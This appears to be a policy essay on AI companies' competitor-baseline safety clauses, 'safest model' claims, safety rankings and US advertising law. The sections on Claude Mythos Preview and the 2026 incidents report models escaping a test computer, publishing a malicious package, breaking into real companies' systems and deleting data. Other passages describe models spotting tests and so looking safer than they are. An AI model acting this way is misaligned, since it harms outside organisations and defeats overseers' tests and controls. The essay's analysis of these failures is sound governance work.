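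The new policy is stricter about procedure. If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how it compares with its competitors, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Normally the chief executive and one other officer decide. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the risk from competitors' models.

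The definition of "highly capable" also depends on a choice of baseline. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of the AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024 into one. Version 3.4 has two tests. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen without significant help from AI. Steady progress doesn't meet the second test, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady rate may simply continue. That is reasonable, but under this test a large marginal contribution from AI may not trigger the commitments.

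According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. It did not think its newest released model met the threshold. The commitments in Appendix A may therefore apply soon, depending on what Anthropic concludes about its competitors.

### Has anyone used a clause?

No company seems to have announced that it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor. OpenAI's own rules would require it to disclose such a change publicly. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". On the danger that its models might act against people's wishes, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on eight claims about its own models and precautions, none of them about a competitor.

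Outsiders would have more trouble noticing if Google or Meta used their clauses. Those companies make the comparison while deciding how dangerous a model is or how much security it needs, so they may never visibly lower a safeguard. Anthropic may also have done more by rewriting its policy than it would have by using the old clause, because it gave up the general promise before a competitor had forced it to.

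Some companies have recently added precautions despite competition. OpenAI now requires new monitoring on its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive wants the industry to slow down but calls a halt to development "infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company might still want to use its clause, because needing a fifth more computing is a serious disadvantage if competitors don't take similar measures.

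### What a company would have to know

According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to relax its safeguards has to establish that a competitor's model has passed a danger threshold, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise total risk. When they wrote, no framework explained how a company would establish this.

Companies find the first of these hard even for their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had worked out whether the model needed them. The doubling test has been harder still. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 report and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the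 threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A competitor would have had only the public version, in which Anthropic had redacted important figures.

The second is harder to judge from outside because companies keep some safeguards secret, for good reasons. A competitor can test how a model answers dangerous questions, but it can't see who monitors the accounts of people who ask them. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Anthropic concedes in Appendix A that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

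Mistakes are also likely to favour relaxing a company's own safeguards, because commercial pressure gives it a motive to overestimate how capable a competitor's model is and underestimate how well that model is safeguarded. Tobacco companies knew far more about their own cigarettes than regulators did, and they used that to their advantage. An AI company making this argument would know much less about the competitor's model than about its own, so even an honest company could get the comparison wrong.

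### When total risk stays level

Suppose the company gets both of those right. Whether it adds to total risk then depends on how the harm happens.

The argument works best for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little if a second one becomes equally helpful. Williams and colleagues list three conditions for this:

- The terrorist knows about the riskier model. People planning an attack may try the best-known chatbot rather than the most dangerous one.
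- Switching to it is easy. An open model may require hardware and skills that a website does not.
- Using both models gives no extra help. One might be better at chemistry and the other at writing code.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Even a partial failure can matter. Suppose that of 100 would-be attackers, 70 would find and use the competitor's model, while 30 would try only the better-known one. If the better-known model's developer drops its safeguards, the number who get help rises from 70 to 100, a 43% increase, even though help was already available to anyone who looked.

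The argument mostly fails for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. One company's bad medical advice does not reduce the number of people another company's could hurt. Suppose companies A and B have 100 million users each. A's chatbot causes one serious harm per million users a year and B's causes three, which makes 400 harms in total. If A lowers its safeguards to B's level, the total rises to 600. If A lowers them but stays slightly safer than B, at 2.9 per million, the total is 590. A rule that safeguards must be "more protective" than a competitor's therefore provides little protection unless the company also takes the condition about overall risk seriously.

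Substitution could still justify some relaxation. If strict safeguards make A's chatbot annoying, its users may leave for B's and face three times the risk. Let *a* be A's present risk per user, *a*′ its risk after relaxing and *b* the risk at B. If relaxing would keep all of A's users, it reduces total harm only if the share who would otherwise have left for B is greater than

(*a*′ − *a*)/(*b* − *a*)

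Raising A's rate from 1 to 1.5 harms per million makes sense if more than a quarter of its users would otherwise leave, but raising it to 2.9 makes sense only if more than 95% would. So a company could defend a small concession that kept many people on the safer product, and refusing to make one could do real harm. But it could hardly ever defend lowering its safety to about the competitor's level.

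Loss of control is different because the danger may come from the AI system itself, whoever uses it. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster, adding a second model with the same chance nearly doubles the total risk. Williams and her co-authors also worry that several escaped systems could make each other more dangerous.

### How small increases add up

Even if a company measures its marginal risk perfectly, a series of acceptable increases can produce an unacceptable total. Suppose that each new model may carry 10% more risk than the last. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times where it started, even though every release stayed within the limit. Five companies that each release two models a year, and measure them against the riskiest one available, could reach that level in a year. A company that wanted to raise risk by 21% could also do it in two permitted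 releases.

Alaga and Chen warn that post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies belong, calls this "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone.

A fixed baseline prevents the drift, but the Forum points out that it could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If someone releases a dangerous open model, nobody can recall the copies. A 2023 baseline would then count that risk against every later model, even though its developer could not remove it. The company could not distinguish a model that made things worse from one that didn't.

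Companies can avoid both errors by publishing how much risk has grown since a fixed date alongside how much the new model adds to it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable. The Forum suggests that companies commit to standards as strict as the industry's current ones and share enough information for that commitment to be checked. This would help only if the industry's standards did not fall.

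European transport regulation also compares new systems with what others are doing, but it uses a better baseline. Under a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The baseline is therefore good current practice, rather than a company that has fallen below it, as in the competitor clauses.

### Overlapping risks

A moral objection to the whole approach is that other people's recklessness is not normally an excuse for endangering bystanders. If a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of leaking a deadly virus, it can't defend itself by pointing to another laboratory with equally bad security. The second laboratory raises the chance of a leak within a year from about 11% to about 21%. People who work in biosecurity do sometimes consider only the added risk, such as when one more laboratory wants to study a virus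 that several already hold. But they do so under strict regulation, which AI developers have not had.

The reply is that the risks from several developers overlap. A catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once, so another developer adds risk only in the cases where nobody else would have caused it. If each developer's chance is independent of the others', the figures are:

| Chance that each developer causes the catastrophe | With two developers | With three | Added by the third |
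|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 20% | 36% | 48.8% | 12.8 points |
| 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 3.2 points |

The reply is correct, but it doesn't help the companies much. When each developer's risk is small, the risks barely overlap, and the third developer adds nearly its full 1%. Overlap makes a large difference only when the total risk is already intolerable. In the last row, each of the three developers can truthfully say it adds only 3.2 points, but those shares add up to just 9.6 of the 99.2 points, so most of the risk is not attributed to any developer.

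The developers use similar methods and may share the same flaws, so their risks may not be independent, which would make the overlap larger at every level of risk. In the extreme case, where either all the models fail or none does, one company stopping alone would achieve nothing, though all of them stopping together could remove the danger. Anthropic makes this kind of argument for version 3. As Anthropic says, the argument supports regulating the whole industry, but it gives weaker support to any one company's decision to go ahead.

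Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams et al. give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, so each owner can say that its marginal contribution was zero. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that recognised a risk, adopted a safeguard and then removed it might be in a worse position than the owners, because it could no longer call the harm unforeseeable.

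### OpenAI's gpt-oss

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows the argument at its best. The two gpt-oss models were the first large language models whose weights OpenAI had released since GPT-2 in 2019. Once people had downloaded them, OpenAI could not withdraw them or stop anyone from training away their safeguards.

OpenAI's researchers therefore tried to do the worst that an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how they trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and at breaking into computer systems, then compared it with other models. The altered model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" danger level in both areas. Compared with the open models already available, it might have slightly increased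 what people could do in biology.

The comparison with o3 supports a claim about absolute danger, that gpt-oss was below the level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. That claim would have held even if no competitor existed, so OpenAI did not need its competitor clause. The comparison with other open models supports the separate, marginal claim that an attacker without gpt-oss could have used something nearly as good.

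The claim about marginal risk is unusually easy to check in this case. Anyone can download the competing open models and test them, and a developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's computer, so there is no hidden monitoring to account for. OpenAI also tested its model after deliberately modifying it for misuse, not just as released, which avoids the mistake behind the official tar ratings. An attacker with more time or better data might still get further than the company's researchers did.

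The release could still have added risk even if gpt-oss was only about as capable as its competitors. OpenAI advertised that the larger model could run on a single high-end graphics chip and the smaller one on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. A well-known and convenient model may reach people who would not have bothered with its competitors, so the conditions on awareness and switching still matter. Risk could also drift upward if the next developer used gpt-oss as its own baseline and added a little more. The release was defensible on the evidence OpenAI published, but the total risk added by a long series of such releases might not be.

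### The competitor baseline under the six questions

| Question in the FDA test | A claim that a model adds little to the risk from competitors' models |
|---|---|
| True in actual use? | Testable for open models; very hard to verify for closed ones |
| Do users switch fully? | No reason to think so; attackers can combine models |
| New use? | Accidents grow with the number of users, and a famous model may draw in new attackers |
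| Compared with the safest option? | Fails, because the baseline is a less careful competitor |
| Do people grasp the remaining risk? | Doubtful, though Anthropic and OpenAI promise to disclose some of it |
| Monitoring? | Mostly by the companies themselves, under policies they can rewrite |

The fifth question fits poorly here because the people at risk are mostly not the users. Smokers who switch to ZYN take the remaining risk themselves, and an honest advertisement can help them decide. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist planned with a chatbot's help may never have used a chatbot. Telling customers about the risk doesn't protect that person, who had no choice between the safer model and the more dangerous one. Tobacco law's population requirement fits better because a regulator makes the decision and must count the effects on people who don't use the product. Under the safety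 frameworks, the company that wants to release the model decides whether the extra risk to everyone else is small enough.

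## "Our safest model yet" and "the safest developer"

AI companies also make simpler comparisons in public, claiming that a new model behaves better than the last one or that the company takes more care than its competitors. Either claim can be true while risk rises, as Anthropic acknowledged about one of its models in April 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Developers usually claim that a model is their "safest yet" in its system card, the report on testing that they publish with a new model. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected customers. Anthropic called the model the "best-aligned" it had released "on essentially every dimension we can measure". A well-aligned model behaves as its developer intends and does not act against people's wishes. Anthropic also wrote that Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related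 risk of any model we have released".

It explained this by comparing a more capable model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads harder climbs and takes clients to more dangerous places. The added danger can outweigh the extra care. A more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong, and its methods are harder for users to follow. People also give it more freedom and watch it less.

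Anthropic saw this last effect in its own staff. They used Mythos Preview widely because it was so reliable and well aligned, often giving it more access than earlier models and involving humans less.

Expected harm is the number of tasks, times the chance of a bad action per task, times the average damage per bad action. "Best-aligned" describes only the chance of a bad action. In Anthropic's tests, deceptive behaviour fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. But if a model misbehaves half as often per task, does 50% more tasks, and causes 50% more damage with each bad action, expected harm rises by about 12%.

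Some of the failures were serious. Researchers asked an early version to escape from an isolated test computer and message the person running the test. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another early version, asked to stop one evaluation, shut down everyone else's similar evaluations too. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. When Anthropic first let staff use these versions, it did not know how risky they were, because its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

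Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the model's overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". That is more useful than "best-aligned" because it describes the level of risk and whether it rose or fell, though it doesn't give a number.

### Which earlier model?

Newer models do not always behave better. Anthropic reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 on most measures and about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos 5, in June, behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes that model in one sentence as a slight regression from July's Opus 5 but an improvement over Mythos 5. An advertisement could mention only the improvement and still be true.

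The risk levels are harder to interpret because they come without numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated its alignment risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The summary of the Mythos 5 card first rated the risk "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June. The rating for Mythos 5.1 was "low rather than very low". A reader can't tell whether the step from "very low" to "low" means 20% more risk or ten times as much.

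A better test score may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough for the tests to still give a reasonably full picture of the model's behaviour. OpenAI finds that newer models recognise tests more often, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026).

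Suppose a model misbehaves 4% of the time when it thinks a situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 10% of tests, the measured rate is 3.6%. If its successor follows the same pattern but suspects half of the tests, the measured rate is 2%. The developer could report a 44% drop in misbehavior although nothing had changed in real use. Real models are unlikely to be so consistent, but even a weaker effect would exaggerate progress. The same effect could inflate OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

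### The incidents of 2026

In its June card, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a fuller assessment in September.

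In each case, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercise and left the connection open.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.
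- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

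In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, and it still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

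Anthropic acknowledged that its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Its comparison with other developers had therefore relied on tests that missed a serious failure. The claim may still have been true, since OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Checking this would require running every company's models through the same misconfigured exercise.

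In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents involving six runs, or roughly one run in 23,500. The behaviour was rare overall because few of the exercises provoked it.

Customers should hear about the fall from 80% to 30%. If it carried over to real use, some customers who weren't told about it could stay on a model that takes harmful actions nearly three times as often. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the real difference is uncertain. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where the safeguards it switched off for the exercises would apply.

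Ranking companies by the number of incidents they disclose would be a mistake, because it would favor companies that don't look for them. Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further incidents as severe.

### The case for a careful developer

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2021, partly over its approach to safety, and co-founded Anthropic. The company's founding argument is that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, so it is better to have developers that take safety seriously among the leaders. Those developers can study the most capable models and show competitors which precautions are practical. Leading also requires a lot of money, so the company has to win customers.

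This argument depends on substitution. It works if Anthropic's customers and researchers would otherwise have gone to a less careful company, but less well if Anthropic brings in people who would not have used AI or makes powerful AI arrive sooner. Saying that powerful AI is "coming anyway" leaves out when it will come, and a few more years might matter a great deal to people working on safety.

Safety also helps Anthropic sell its models. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, reports that the company's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors', but she thinks it worries the public. Airlines learned to keep safety out of their advertising because it reminds people of crashes, and by the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flying and maintenance work. Anthropic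 opened a television advertisement with a burning house and asked viewers whether AI can be trusted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he first took it for satire.

If Gioino is right, safety claims could reduce uptake, which would make them quite different from the claims for light cigarettes. The polls she cites show widespread distrust of AI, but they also show use still climbing, so distrust hasn't stopped people from using it.

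De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies. They concluded that the documents present the companies as responsible stewards while leaving it unclear who is accountable when something goes wrong. Their conclusion is an interpretation of the documents and doesn't show how customers respond to them.

### First place with a C+

The best-known safety ranking of AI developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks. Anthropic ranked first of nine companies in the July edition, with a C+.

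| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |

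An A is worth 4.0. Existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, is the industry's weakest area. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew against absolute standards, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, missing a C+ by 0.02 points.

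Publishing information therefore counts as much as preparing for catastrophe. Anthropic would still lead without the information-sharing grade, since its other published letter grades average about 2.4 and OpenAI's about 2.0. Some indicators are also debatable, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now.

The institute relies mainly on public information, can't verify what companies report, and warns that its measures of harm are incomplete. It stopped collecting evidence before the July disclosures. The grades mostly describe practices, so nobody can convert the gap between a C+ and a C into a difference in risk.

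The ranking still turned into a stronger claim. Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) began with "The safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had given Anthropic a C+, the highest of nine mediocre or failing grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported both the first place and the grade.

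Two newer comparisons measure other aspects of safety. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open models doing worst. A company could lead one of these rankings and trail in another. For instance, the Mythos 5 incident would not lower a score for refusing harmful requests, because the model's instructions described a legitimate exercise.

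### Raising standards or speeding up the race

The evidence that Anthropic has raised standards is mostly about timing. It published its safety framework in September 2023, its main competitors followed, and California now requires large AI developers to publish one. But companies also promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit that they would publish such frameworks, and legal deadlines have since encouraged fuller ones. Anthropic probably deserves some credit, since it showed that a leading developer could publish a framework and still compete.

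Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and its reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic was not clearly the first, since Google and OpenAI had adopted their competitor clauses a year before Anthropic dropped its general promise.

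The evidence that Anthropic speeds up the race is largely theoretical. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies moves resources towards speed. Anthropic's founding split the industry further. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified AI race, and those who fell behind were more inclined to take risks. If companies behave the same way, a careful developer that takes the lead may make its competitors less careful.

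In June 2026 the US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and it later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model. The two companies reached that level of capability at nearly the same time, which could mean that the technology would have been developed anyway or that each company was pushing the other.

### When safety work leads to more risk

Economists have modelled how a developer might use up a gain in safety by building something more dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has the simplest version, with one developer. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, *S*, and the developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), which falls with capability and rises with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and any other outcome is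 worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value it puts on a world without AI. It therefore maximises

*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives *C* = *S* − *k*. With *k* = 1, the results are:

| Safety work | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | The same chance if capability had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
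| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

Doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 makes catastrophe more likely, because the developer then triples the AI's capability. If the developer thinks a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe (*k* = 0), the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% regardless of how much safety work is done. Safety work helps only if the developer thinks a world without AI is worse than a catastrophe.

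These results depend on strong assumptions, including that the benefits of capability never run out and that the developer knows the risk exactly. They also use only one possible formula for survival. The most important assumption is that worry about safety is holding the developer back. If the developer is already building the most capable AI it can, safety work can't lead it to build a more capable one, and the last column applies. One reader of the essay doubted that developers now show much restraint. The author largely agreed but thought this could change as AI became more powerful.

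Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains a 2022 model of several competing companies that Robert Trager, who also sits on the AI Safety Index's panel, worked on with colleagues. Each company chooses a balance between safety and performance, and a better-performing AI is more likely to win. A research breakthrough then makes AI safer at every level of performance, and every company learns of it. This gives each company room to take more risk to beat the others, and in some cases the added risk cancels the whole safety benefit.

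Total risk can even rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice. It requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for deciding who wins. When companies are already near the limit of what they can build, safety improvements always reduce risk. (The model ignores the possibility that safety research also pushes that limit outwards.)

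In these models, a reckless developer has no restraint left to give up, so safety research simply makes its AI safer. A careful developer may respond to better safety by doing things it had held back from, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview more access. The pause on releases that Anthropic announced in November suggests that worries about safety do hold it back. That restraint is good for safety now, but according to these models it also means that Anthropic will partly offset later safety gains by taking more risks.

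*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a related model to address more directly whether to favour a safer developer. It found that helping a developer that is *much* more safety-conscious than its competitors often improves safety, while helping one that is only *somewhat* more so can often do harm. On this model, the case for favouring Anthropic depends on a large gap in safety-consciousness. The index puts Anthropic 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI and 2.33 ahead of Mistral, but those points don't measure safety-consciousness as the model defines it.

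### Both claims under the FDA test

| Question in the FDA test | "Our best-aligned model" | "The safest developer" |
|---|---|---|
| True in actual use? | Often true in tests, but the tests missed the failures behind the 2026 incidents | Plausible for published practices; unproven for harm |
| Do users switch fully? | Unknown | Unknown; a business can use several developers' models |
| New use? | Yes at Anthropic, where staff gave Mythos Preview more access and less supervision | Unknown |
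| Compared with the safest option? | Not always, since an older Claude model sometimes behaves better | No, only with other AI developers |
| Do people grasp the remaining risk? | Anthropic explains it well, but in a system card of about 200 pages | Doubtful, when a C+ becomes "the safest AI company in the world" |
| Monitoring? | Mostly by the developer, though METR is investigating the 2026 incidents | Outside rankings, which depend on what companies disclose |

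The third question matters most for the claim about developers. A bank might move all its work to Anthropic from a competitor with weaker safeguards, while a hospital that had kept AI out might adopt it because Anthropic's record reassured it. "Safer than our competitors" may be true for both customers, but the hospital's alternative was to use no AI. If Anthropic's models carried 20% less risk than the competitor's, one such hospital for every four banks of the same size would cancel the reduction in harm. The hospital might still gain more from AI than it risked, but to judge that, it would need to compare AI with its existing staff and software.

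Nobody seems to have published figures on how many of Anthropic's customers resemble the bank and how many resemble the hospital. The company could find out by asking new business customers what they used before, who did the work, and whether they still pay another AI developer six months later. It could also randomly assign potential customers to receive sales material that either emphasises safety or does not. If the safety material mainly won over businesses that had not used AI, the safety claim would be leading more businesses to use AI. If it mainly led customers to cancel contracts with less careful developers, Anthropic would have much better evidence for its founding argument.

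## What the law requires of safety claims about AI

US law requires Anthropic to have evidence for its safety claims, but not to find out which customers those claims win over. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, and the FTC can take action afterwards if it had none. Tobacco is an exception because section 911 requires companies to get permission first. AI companies are subject to the general rule and a few new state laws, so they can call a model or a car safer than another without getting permission.

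### Evidence before the claim

Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement, a company needs evidence for what its advertising implies as well as for what it states outright, and a company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. How much evidence is enough depends on six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts consider reasonable. Considering the benefits and the cost gives some protection to true, useful claims, since demanding expensive proof could keep them from the public.

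A company that makes a claim first and tests it later has broken the law even if the tests prove the claim true, although the FTC will often decide not to sue. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 behaved better than other developers' models. If the FTC treated that as advertising, it would ask whether Anthropic's tests at the time were good enough to support the claim. Anthropic's admission in September that its tests had missed serious misalignment would not prove that it had lacked a reasonable basis in June. But the FTC could also argue that the claim was false, and it could use later evidence to show that. Repeating the claim after September without new tests would be much harder to defend.

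Because the rule covers only objective claims, a company can reduce its legal risk by being vague. Waymo needs evidence for its "82% fewer" claim, but a company that says it cares about safety needs hardly any. A superlative can still count as an objective claim if it is measurable. Akin Gump's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* describes a December 2024 case against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for its claim that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates.

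### Evolv and Workado

The FTC's November 2024 case against Evolv Technologies involved a comparative safety claim. Evolv sold AI-powered weapons scanners to more than 800 American schools. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that the scanners would detect all weapons, and that they were more accurate than metal detectors, gave fewer false alarms and cut labour costs by 70%. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone used to stab a student. School officials then made the system more sensitive, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. Evolv later advised schools to add conveyor belts and sort harmless items by hand, which made the scanners more like metal detectors.

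*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes a second charge. Evolv had advertised a test of its scanners by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove negative findings from their report.

Evolv settled, agreeing not to misrepresent its scanners' performance, including in comparison with metal detectors, and to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It did not have to pay a fine or refund schools' past payments. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC could not use this kind of lawsuit to recover money for past violations, and Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, thought even the cancellations were at the "very edge" of its authority.

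Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Federal Register (2025), the claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT. Independent tests on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, which the FTC compared to a coin toss. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify only academic writing. As with the smoking machine, results in one setting were a poor guide to results in another.

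The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement and report on its compliance for four years. Each violation of such an order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088, but the order does not fine Workado for the original claim. A company that expects similar treatment risks little financially from a first offence, apart from legal costs and bad publicity.

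Both cases were fairly easy because a missed knife or a misclassified essay is a clear error. It is much less clear what a company should measure to support a claim about chatbot safety. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards for evidence about AI performance were still developing.

### The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

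On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi reported that the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). CBS News reported that the investigation had begun that summer (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

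A subpoena is a way of gathering evidence, not an accusation, and the FTC has not said which claims interest it, if any. But its staff could use the marketing and internal records to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A similar comparison badly hurt the tobacco companies' case before Judge Kessler.

### State laws and lawsuits

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, prohibits developers of the most advanced AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

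The rule is narrow because California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's claim about undesired answers in mental-health conversations and claims about crash rates would normally fall outside the rule.

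The definition also partly settles which baseline applies. According to a summary by the California Assembly, it excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore discount information that a search engine would find, but not information available only from a competitor's chatbot. This keeps the baseline from rising as each model is measured against the last, but only for risk from information, not for risk from a model's ability to attack computers or escape control.

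A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. This is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, where saying nothing is safest. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

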